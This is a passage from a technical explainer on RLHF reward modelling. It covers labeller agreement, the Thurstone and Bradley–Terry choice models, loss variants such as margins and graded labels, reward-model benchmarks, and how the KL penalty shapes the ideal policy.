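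Agreement also depends on what labellers are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall judgement, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.53% when they judged only safety. Labellers who give an overall judgement have to decide how much each quality counts, and they decide differently.

Recent datasets show a similar spread. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, with ties allowed. AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, possibly in part because they make the same mistakes. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a protocol with four criteria and chose among four labels, two of them kinds of tie. All three gave the same label in 70 of 100 cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.67 and 0.77, well above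 the 45% to 55% in the table for InstructGPT's labellers, whose task was much less clearly defined.

Labellers can agree much less when they give scores. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers scored AI answers, and the agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320, where 1 is perfect. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tested scoring and comparisons against each other. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the experts' rankings were closer to the consensus when they came from comparisons. This is stronger evidence for using comparisons than the early researchers' impressions, at least for aesthetic judgements.

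### What 72.6% agreement implies

When labellers disagree on a comparison, no reward model can predict every label. Their agreement rate gives a range for the best accuracy a reward model could reach.

Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each labeller picks the majority's answer with probability p. Two labellers agree if both pick that answer or both pick the other one, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726,

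which gives p ≈ 0.84. A reward model that always favoured the majority's answer would match a single label about 84% of the time.

Suppose instead that all labellers agree on some pairs and effectively choose at random on the rest. An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that they all agree on about 45% of pairs and choose at random on the other 55%, because 0.45 + 0.55/2 ≈ 0.726. The best possible reward model would match a labeller's choice on all of the first group and half of the second, which is also 72.6% of pairs.

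With any other mixture of easy and hard pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach is between 72.6% and 84%. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. The 72.4% figure is almost the highest possible if every pair was either clear or a coin-flip, but about 11 points below it if all pairs were equally hard.

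Collecting several labels for each pair can help distinguish these cases. On pairs with enough labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that replacing one label with the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreements had come from labellers choosing at random, the majority would have been as random as a single label, and agreement would have stayed at 72%. If all pairs had been equally hard, and researchers had chosen in the same way as labellers, agreement should have risen to about 78%. The result is much closer to 78%, which suggests a ceiling near the top of the range for Reddit summaries, though this may not hold for the more varied requests that people send to chat models.

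These calculations assume that labellers choose independently and are interchangeable. If labellers have lasting differences in taste, a reward model given each labeller's identity could beat the ceiling. If they all read too quickly and miss the same mistakes, they agree more often, which raises the ceiling without making their labels more accurate.

### One label per pair

Most comparisons get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues did this to cover as many comparisons as possible, and took only about 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. For 5% of their questions, Ziegler and colleagues collected answers from five people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that many open datasets have varied annotators who each rate different answers. One of the datasets it uses has a single labeller for most comparisons, and another has three to five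 for every pair.

Collecting one label per pair can be a sensible use of a budget. The money for 30,000 judgements buys one label on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000, and a reward model may learn more from the 30,000 pairs because they cover a wider range of answers. Stiennon and colleagues also found that excluding workers with low agreement rates didn't make their reward model more accurate.

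Most datasets have only one label for most pairs. A single label can't show whether a second person would have chosen differently, or whether the same person would choose differently a week later, so any agreement rate has to come from a small subset of pairs that more than one person labelled. Comparisons that users make inside a product usually have no such subset, because only one person ever sees each pair.

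## The choice model that turns comparisons into utilities

Most pairs of answers have one label, which records the answer the labeller picked, but developers need a number for every answer. They get those numbers by assuming a model of how people choose. Psychologists were using one such model to rate handwriting in the 1920s, and a mathematician used another to rank chess players.

### Utility plus noise

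In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens on different occasions may not always pick the same one. The excellence she perceives in each must therefore fluctuate around some typical level.

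In current terms, each answer has a utility u, and a labeller perceives that utility plus some random noise ε. She picks whichever answer looks better at that moment, so she picks A over B when

u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B).

The noise rarely reverses the order of A and B when A's utility is far above B's, but often does when the two utilities are close. Calculating the exact probability of a reversal requires an assumption about how the noise is distributed.

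Thurstone used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In the simplest version of his model, Case V, the noise on every specimen has the same standard deviation s, and the noise on one specimen is unrelated to the noise on the other. The difference between two such noises is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √2·s, so

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·s)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If labellers pick A over B 70% of the time, A's utility is about 0.74s above B's.

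For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes perceptions follow a bell curve, so the curve holds by definition. He called this scale an artificial construct. For a group of people, the bell curve is an assumption, which he thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" over particular features of a specimen. He soon relied on this assumption for opinions as well as handwriting. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies Case V to a whole group of observers.

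In RLHF, too, the noise can come from differences between people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the usual formula by assuming that each labeller has a fixed bias about every answer, so the randomness comes only from which labeller gets the pair.

### From Gumbel noise to Bradley–Terry

The standard RLHF formula follows from a different noise distribution, the Gumbel, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Suppose the noise on each answer is Gumbel and independent, and write a and b for the utilities of A and B. You can then work out the chance that A wins in three steps:

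1. The labeller perceives A at some level t. The probability density for that level is e^(a−t) · exp(−e^(a−t)).
2. A wins if she perceives B below t, which has probability exp(−e^(b−t)).
3. Multiply the two and integrate over every possible t. Substituting w = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of e^a · exp(−(e^a + e^b)w) from w = 0 to infinity, which equals e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^a gives

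P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))) = σ(u(A) − u(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had used an equivalent formula for chess tournaments in 1929. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula without mentioning noise. He assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B stays the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a strength, and the probability that people choose it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. When there are two options and the strength of an answer is e^u, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

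Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with showing that Thurstone's Case V becomes equivalent to Luce's rule when Gumbel noise replaces Gaussian noise. Yellott proved that the Gumbel is the only distribution that gives this equivalence when people choose among three options, but that some other distributions give the same choice probabilities for pairs. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot show that labellers' noise is Gumbel, and the main reason to assume Gumbel noise is its convenient formula.

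The choice between Gaussian and logistic noise hardly matters when neither response is strongly preferred. With suitable units, the probabilities given by the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. On very lopsided pairs, however, the small probability that the labeller picks the less-preferred response can differ a lot in proportional terms.

### Odds that multiply

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeller prefers A to B are e^(u(A) − u(B)), so the logarithm of the odds is the utility gap. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

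Suppose labellers comparing the moon-landing answers pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 7/3 for A over B and 4 for B over C. The model then predicts odds of 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3, for A over C, which is a probability of about 90%, even if no labeller has compared A with C. This makes it possible to put thousands of answers on one scale without comparing each with all the others.

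Thurstone's model predicts 91% for the same pair. But if the two observed rates were both 95%, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that C beats A once in 362 comparisons, while Thurstone's would predict about once in 2,000.

Both predictions can be badly wrong. B is lively and partly false, while A and C are both sober and accurate. Labellers who compare A and C directly might credit C for its extra detail and pick A only 60% of the time. These choices contain no loop, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. But no set of utilities can produce 70%, 80% and 60% under the Bradley–Terry model, which constrains the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions.

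### Reading the gap off the disagreement

The table gives the Bradley–Terry gap for several pick rates, with the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) if labellers compare a pair 100 times.

| Share who pick A over B | Utility gap | Standard error after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 |
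| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

In the last row, every labeller picks A. A utility gap of 5 fits those choices well, a gap of 10 fits them better, and a larger gap always fits better still. Unanimous choices therefore show the order of the two utilities but not the size of the gap.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study utilities that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that a program can efficiently learn to predict further choices from noiseless comparisons, but that for many ways of drawing the pairs, it can't recover the weights from a reasonable number of comparisons. If the program can choose which pairs to ask about, it can recover the weights, with or without noise, because it can keep looking for pairs that are nearly tied.

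The standard errors in the table rise with the gap. Thurstone likewise warned that, in his own model, observed rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable. A lopsided pair is easy to put in order, but the size of its gap is hard to estimate, so developers who need to know how much better one answer is should prefer closer pairs. Lopsided pairs suit developers who only want to know which answer is better. Sun and colleagues also conclude from their error bounds that comparisons should be between answers fairly close in utility.

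In practice labellers don't compare a pair 100 times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating a separate score for each of N items from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A typical RLHF dataset with N answers has N/2 comparisons, since each answer appears in only one.

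A reward model avoids this problem by learning from features that answers share. If 100 prompts each have one lively answer and one dull one that are otherwise alike, and labellers pick the lively answer 70 times, the reward model can learn to add 0.85 for liveliness, even though no single pair has a measurable pick rate. It can then score a lively answer it has never seen. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way approaches the true utilities, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, that utility varies smoothly with the features, and that very lopsided pairs are rare.

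### What comparisons leave undetermined

The added constant can be different for every prompt. If you add 10 to the utility of every answer to a prompt about the moon landing, every predicted choice stays the same, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. So a score of 5 for a moon-landing answer and 2 for an answer about tax doesn't mean that the first answer is better. This is harmless while the policy is choosing among answers to one prompt, but it matters if developers compare scores across prompts, for example by throwing out every training example that scores below 3.

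Comparisons between answers to different prompts would determine these constants. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated labellers and got better reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Their simulated labellers worked from a score for every answer. A person would have to decide whether an explanation of the moon landing is better than an explanation of tax, and it isn't clear what "better" would mean there.

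The unit of utility is also a convention. Economists use a version of this model, called the logit model, for choices among several options. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that choices determine only the product of the utilities and a scale parameter, which is larger when there is less noise. Researchers usually set this parameter to 1, but Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists even though the data don't determine it.

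Suppose labellers become more careful and the noise in their judgements halves. A 70% majority for one answer over another becomes 84%, and the fitted gap between the two rewards doubles from 0.85 to 1.69. Every other reward doubles too, even though the answers haven't changed.

The ratio between two gaps in utility does not change when a constant is added to every utility or the unit is changed. If a 70% majority prefers A to B and an 80% majority prefers B to C, then B is about 1.6 times as far above C as A is above B. This makes the utility cardinal, provided the assumptions hold.

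### What the model assumes

The standard derivation, as Bierlaire presents it, assumes that noise is independent across options and people and has the same scale for all of them. Applying the result to pooled comparisons requires further assumptions.

| Assumption | Everyday failure | Effect on the fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer has one utility, whatever it is compared with | You choose soup over salad for warmth, salad over a sandwich for health, and the sandwich over soup because it is filling | They are a compromise that contradicts some of the choices |
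| Noise has the same size for every pair and person | A cook can tell which of two soups is saltier, but only guesses which of two wines is older | A hard-to-judge pair looks closer in quality than it is |
| Judgements are independent | After an outstanding essay, a teacher marks the next few harshly | They look more certain than they are, and may be biased |
| Other options don't matter | A medium coffee looks more sensible once the café adds an enormous one | They depend on which other answers happened to be on the screen |
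| All labellers share the utility | One friend wants the hottest curry on the menu and another the mildest | A strong difference in taste looks like a close call |

The assumption about noise is easy to overlook because unequal noise is not obvious in the comparison data. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Judgements of B vary one and a half times as much as judgements of A, and judgements of C vary one and a half times as much as judgements of B. He places the specimens so that judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. The gap between C and B is one and a half times the gap between B and A, even though the majorities are equal.

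Thurstone's second example is closer to what happens with chat models. B and C are equally good, but C is much harder to judge, so perhaps 90% or 95% of judges prefer B to A, while only 70% or 80% prefer C to A. An answer about an unfamiliar subject is like C, since labellers' impressions of it vary widely. Its fitted utility will be too low if it is mostly compared with weaker answers, and too high if it is mostly compared with stronger ones. Thurstone thought equal noise was a fair assumption for judging lifted weights but an unlikely one for judging English compositions, which are much more like what labellers read.

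Luce's rule also assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others, which is doubtful for text. Suppose people are equally likely to choose answer A or answer B, and developers add a paraphrase of B. Luce's rule gives each of the three a one-third chance, but people who see that B and its paraphrase are the same answer would probably still choose A about half the time. This problem can't show up in strictly pairwise data, but it could in rankings of four to nine answers, as in InstructGPT.

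A good fit doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. Revelle, a psychologist who wrote widely used software for Thurstone's method, warns in its documentation that 100 random orderings give a practically perfect fit. Random choices split every pair about evenly, which is what a model with equal utilities predicts.

The fifth assumption is that labellers share a utility. Thurstone worried about this assumption when he wrote about split groups. If a pair of answers divides people 50–50, the choice model assigns a utility gap of zero, whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

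### Fitting a model that is false

None of these failures stops the software from returning utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those utilities are. With enough data, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted pick rates are closest to the real ones, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the real pick rate for a pair is p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

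p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q = p and grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong.

The earlier rates of 70% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for A over C show how the weighting affects the fit. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model predicts 57%, 67% and 73%, missing each rate by 13 points. If their preferences stay the same but they compare A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the model predicts 67%, 77% and 87%. It is then within 3 points on the common pairs and 27 points off on the rare one.

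The fitted utilities can even rank answers in the wrong order. Say labellers compare each pair of three other answers, X, Y and Z, equally often, and pick X over Y 55% of the time, X over Z 60% and Y over Z 95%. Labellers usually prefer X to either of the others, but Y gets the highest fitted utility because its large margin over Z outweighs its narrow loss to X. The fitted model predicts that labellers will pick X over Y only 41% of the time.

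Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They built one set of preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another that broke it, with the same closest Bradley–Terry utilities for both. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities were about equally close to those utilities for both sets, but the average error in predicted pick rates was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to using the wrong model.

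Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The utility of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. Developers can meet this condition by having a strong model write all the preferred answers and a weak one all the rejected ones. The condition fails when someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may then be wrong.

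Bradley–Terry can describe the comparisons perfectly and still recover a utility that has little to do with what readers need. In the two-source arrangement, for example, the utility measures how much an answer resembles the strong model's writing. If the strong model often uses bullet points, the reward model will give higher scores to answers that use them.

The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model works on new answers. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which is high when any important difference between two candidate utilities on the new answers would also show up in the compared pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had low connectivity to that test, and models trained on them were about 74%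 and 75% accurate. A third dataset, SHP, had smaller utility gaps but much higher connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences between them, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary, because a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, and any transformation that preserves the order will do. On this view, it doesn't matter if the model predicts that labellers prefer A to C 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, because A ranks first either way.

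A simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry splits each comparison into two separate examples, one winner and one loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether an answer won, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers usually did better than Bradley–Terry reward models. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers suggests a much higher error rate.

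The classifiers did comparably well even though the simulated labellers in these runs followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the usual approach assumes. But the experiments tested the reward only in best-of-N sampling, where the language model wrote 500 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. This procedure ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. So does ranking answers, or picking the best and worst as a new training pair, as Swamy and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues are right about these uses if the reward model puts the answers in the correct order, but the example of X, Y and Z shows that this is not guaranteed.

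In RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, by contrast, the gaps between rewards directly set the ideal policy's probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), gives the standard formula for this policy. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

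Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give A, B or C, and β is 1. The pick rates of 70% and 80% correspond to rewards of 2.23, 1.39 and 0, and the ideal penalised policy gives A 65% of the time, B 28% and C 7%. Rewards of 1.5, 1.4 and 0 put the answers in the same order, but the policy then gives A 47% of the time, B 43% and C 10%. Best-of-N sampling would choose A under either set of rewards whenever A was among the samples, but the penalised policy tells many more children that things on the Moon weigh nothing under the second set than under the first.

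If more careful labelling doubles every reward, the same β lets the policy drift further, and the policy gives A 84% of the time. Developers can correct for this by doubling β, because the doubling multiplies all the gaps between rewards by the same factor, but changing β can't correct gaps that are wrong relative to one another.

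## Fitting the reward model and training the chat model on it

A reward model is a language model with a new, much smaller output layer. An ordinary language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and its output layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. The replacement layer multiplies each number in the list by its own weight and adds up the results to give a single score. Lambert says developers often take the score at the final token, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer.

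Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started from a model trained on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues added a layer to output the score and gave it random weights, so its first scores were meaningless. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters because this saved computing and because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

### How comparisons move the scores

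Fitting means adjusting the network so that the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest possible probability to the choices labellers actually made. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt and r is the score. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, and σ turns it into the predicted probability that a labeller would choose as this one did.

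| Reward gap | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradient, the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, equals the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected. Training therefore changes the scores a lot when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice and hardly at all when it confidently predicts the right one.

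Suppose labellers compare answers A and B 100 times and pick A 70 times. If the reward model predicts that they pick A with probability p, training on each of the 70 choices of A raises A's reward relative to B's in proportion to 1 − p, and each of the 30 choices of B lowers it in proportion to p. These effects balance when 70(1 − p) = 30p, so p = 0.7 and A's reward is about 0.85 higher than B's.

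This result depends on the logarithm. If developers instead maximised the average probability of the recorded choices, the best prediction for this pair would be 100% for A, because 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) increases with p. The model would then learn which answer was better but not by how much.

Most pairs have only one label, so no opposing choice on the same pair stops the gap between the two responses' rewards from growing. Only differing choices on similar pairs can limit the gap, and a large network can still fit those by memorising individual labels. Lambert says the usual precaution is to go through the data only once.

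Training on shuffled comparisons from InstructGPT's rankings caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, because the same answer could contribute to as many as eight updates. Ouyang and colleagues instead processed all the comparisons for a prompt together, combining them into one update. They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons. Otherwise, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because its ranking contains more pairs.

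The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't set their zero point. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with summaries written by Reddit users. A positive score then means, roughly, better than a typical demonstration. But every prompt gets the same shift, so it doesn't fix the separate constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

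### Accuracy on new labellers

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They rotated the groups and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But all five groups came from that team, so the test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of people with different backgrounds or instructions.

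Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the reward model scores two responses. On the pair that labellers split 70–30, a model that predicts A with 70% probability and one that predicts A with 99% probability are both right 70% of the time. Their average losses are 0.61 and 1.39, and the second is higher because that model is confidently wrong about three choices in ten. The policies trained on them would also differ, since the second model scores A much further above B.

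### Using more of each judgement

The standard loss ignores how strongly a labeller preferred an answer. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to use this information by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m).

In Lambert's example, the preferred answer is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, for a margin of 3. If the reward model already scores them 3 apart, the standard loss has a gradient of 0.05 and hardly changes the model. Adding the margin to the loss raises the gradient to 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

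Adding a margin changes what the scores mean. If labellers split 70–30 on a pair and every judgement has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by about 1.43, rather than the 0.85 that matches the 70–30 split. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefits shrank as they scaled up.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested several alternatives on the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Most pairs had at least three usable annotations. The researchers averaged the three most similar ones, then excluded pairs whose judgements varied widely or averaged near zero. This left 6,766 training pairs.

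Their new loss multiplied the standard loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, so a "much better" judgement counted three times. They also trained regression models, which predict an answer's rating directly, without using comparisons. The scores below are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model earns a point when it rates the better answer higher, and the overall score is the average across four categories.

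| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression first, then Bradley–Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

With about 3,000 test pairs, chance alone can move a score by about half a point, and Wang and colleagues treat 92.7 and 93.0 as practically equal. The results suggest that preference strength is worth using, but the method matters, since adding the margin to the standard loss did not improve the score. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before giving a verdict scored lower, at 88.1.

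Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured some differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to record. In a regression model, a gap of 1 between two scores means one rating point, whereas Bradley–Terry models are designed to make it mean odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring answer.

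Other methods keep the ties and the weak preferences that developers often discard. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and threw away the rest. Liu and colleagues replace the either-or label with a number z between 0 and 1, and use the loss

−z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap).

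A tie has z = 0.5, so its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If "slightly better" has z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the better response scores log 3 (about 1.1) higher than the other.

Here z is the share of people who would prefer the answer, and the method assumes that labels match this share on average. The label "slightly better" may not match it, because everyone might agree that A is slightly better than B, which would make the true share 100%. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, but annotators would then be guessing what other people prefer instead of judging the two texts themselves.

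In their tests, labels with five grades of preference raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. On new pairs from the training dataset, the gain was less than half a percentage point. The labels came from another reward model and satisfied the assumption by construction, so the experiment shows what graded labels could add if labellers used the grades perfectly. With the total number of comparisons fixed, the best share of ties was a quarter for the Gemma model and three-quarters for the Llama model.

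The loss can also be computed on a whole ranking of several answers. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. A ranking of nine answers is then eight successive choices instead of 36 pairs. With the rewards of 2.23, 1.39 and 0 from the moon-landing example, the probability of choosing A first is 0.65 and the probability of then choosing B over C is 0.8, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%. Lambert says that none of these modifications has become standard practice.

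### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Reward models have more room to improve than RewardBench scores above 90 suggest, since they score lower on harder tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares many models on RewardBench and two newer benchmarks, PPE and RMB. PPE has one part for human preferences and another for answers whose correctness can be checked.

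| Model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| The paper's own model, 32 billion parameters | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |

Skywork's model has the highest RewardBench score in the comparison and the lowest average on the other tests. One likely reason is contamination, meaning that RewardBench's questions or close copies of them are in training data. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages for this reason. Contamination would also weaken the evidence from Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who both relied on RewardBench, because a change that raises a model's score there by a point or two may not improve its results on other tests.

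The paper's own model gives each answer a probability for each of several possible ratings instead of one score. To predict a preference between two answers, it calculates how often a rating drawn for one would exceed a rating drawn for the other. This can represent an answer that some people love and others hate, which a single score can't. The model has the best average results on PPE and RMB in the comparison, although even these are mostly between 64 and 76.

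Most of the public models in the comparison date from 2024, so the scores are more informative about the benchmarks than about the best reward models in use now. The number of benchmarks has also grown, and Lambert's bibliography includes a second version of RewardBench and tests for other languages, reworded inputs and models that operate computers. Like InstructGPT's accuracy figure, tests that check only which answer scores higher ignore the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change the result.

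### Training the policy

Once the reward model is ready, training the policy requires prompts but no more labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an answer more likely if it scores better than expected. A separate network, initialised from the reward model, estimates the expected score.

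Developers train the policy with reinforcement learning, which works with the probabilities of whole answers, because they can't differentiate the reward through sampled text as they differentiate the reward model's loss. An answer is a sequence of separate tokens, and a tiny change in the policy's parameters either leaves a sampled token the same or replaces it with another, so the score doesn't change smoothly with the parameters.

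The objective is the average, over prompts and over the policy's answers, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

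Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was fitted on. The scores become less reliable as the outputs move away from that text, and training can raise them while the answers get worse.

When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added another term, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Fine-tuning without it had made the models worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The derivation below omits this term.

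### Which policy is best for a given reward

The moon-landing example used the formula for the ideal policy without proving it. For a single prompt, with x left out of the notation, the formula is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To show that π* is the best policy:

1. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
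2. Put this expression for r(y) into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving β log Z minus β times the average of log(π(y)/π*(y)) over the policy's answers.
3. That average is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Since β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, the objective is highest when π = π*.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so this factor cancels. The undetermined constant for each prompt therefore has no effect on the ideal policy.

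### From a 70% majority to 99.98%

For two answers, the formula gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model fits perfectly, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that labellers pick A over B. The policy raises those odds to the power 1/β. Suppose labellers prefer A 70% of the time, and the reference model answers only A or B, with equal probability. The labellers' odds are 7/3. With β = 1, the policy's odds are also 7/3, so it answers A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, they are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784, so it answers A about 99.98% of the time.

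| Share of labellers' choices for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98.6% | 99.98% |

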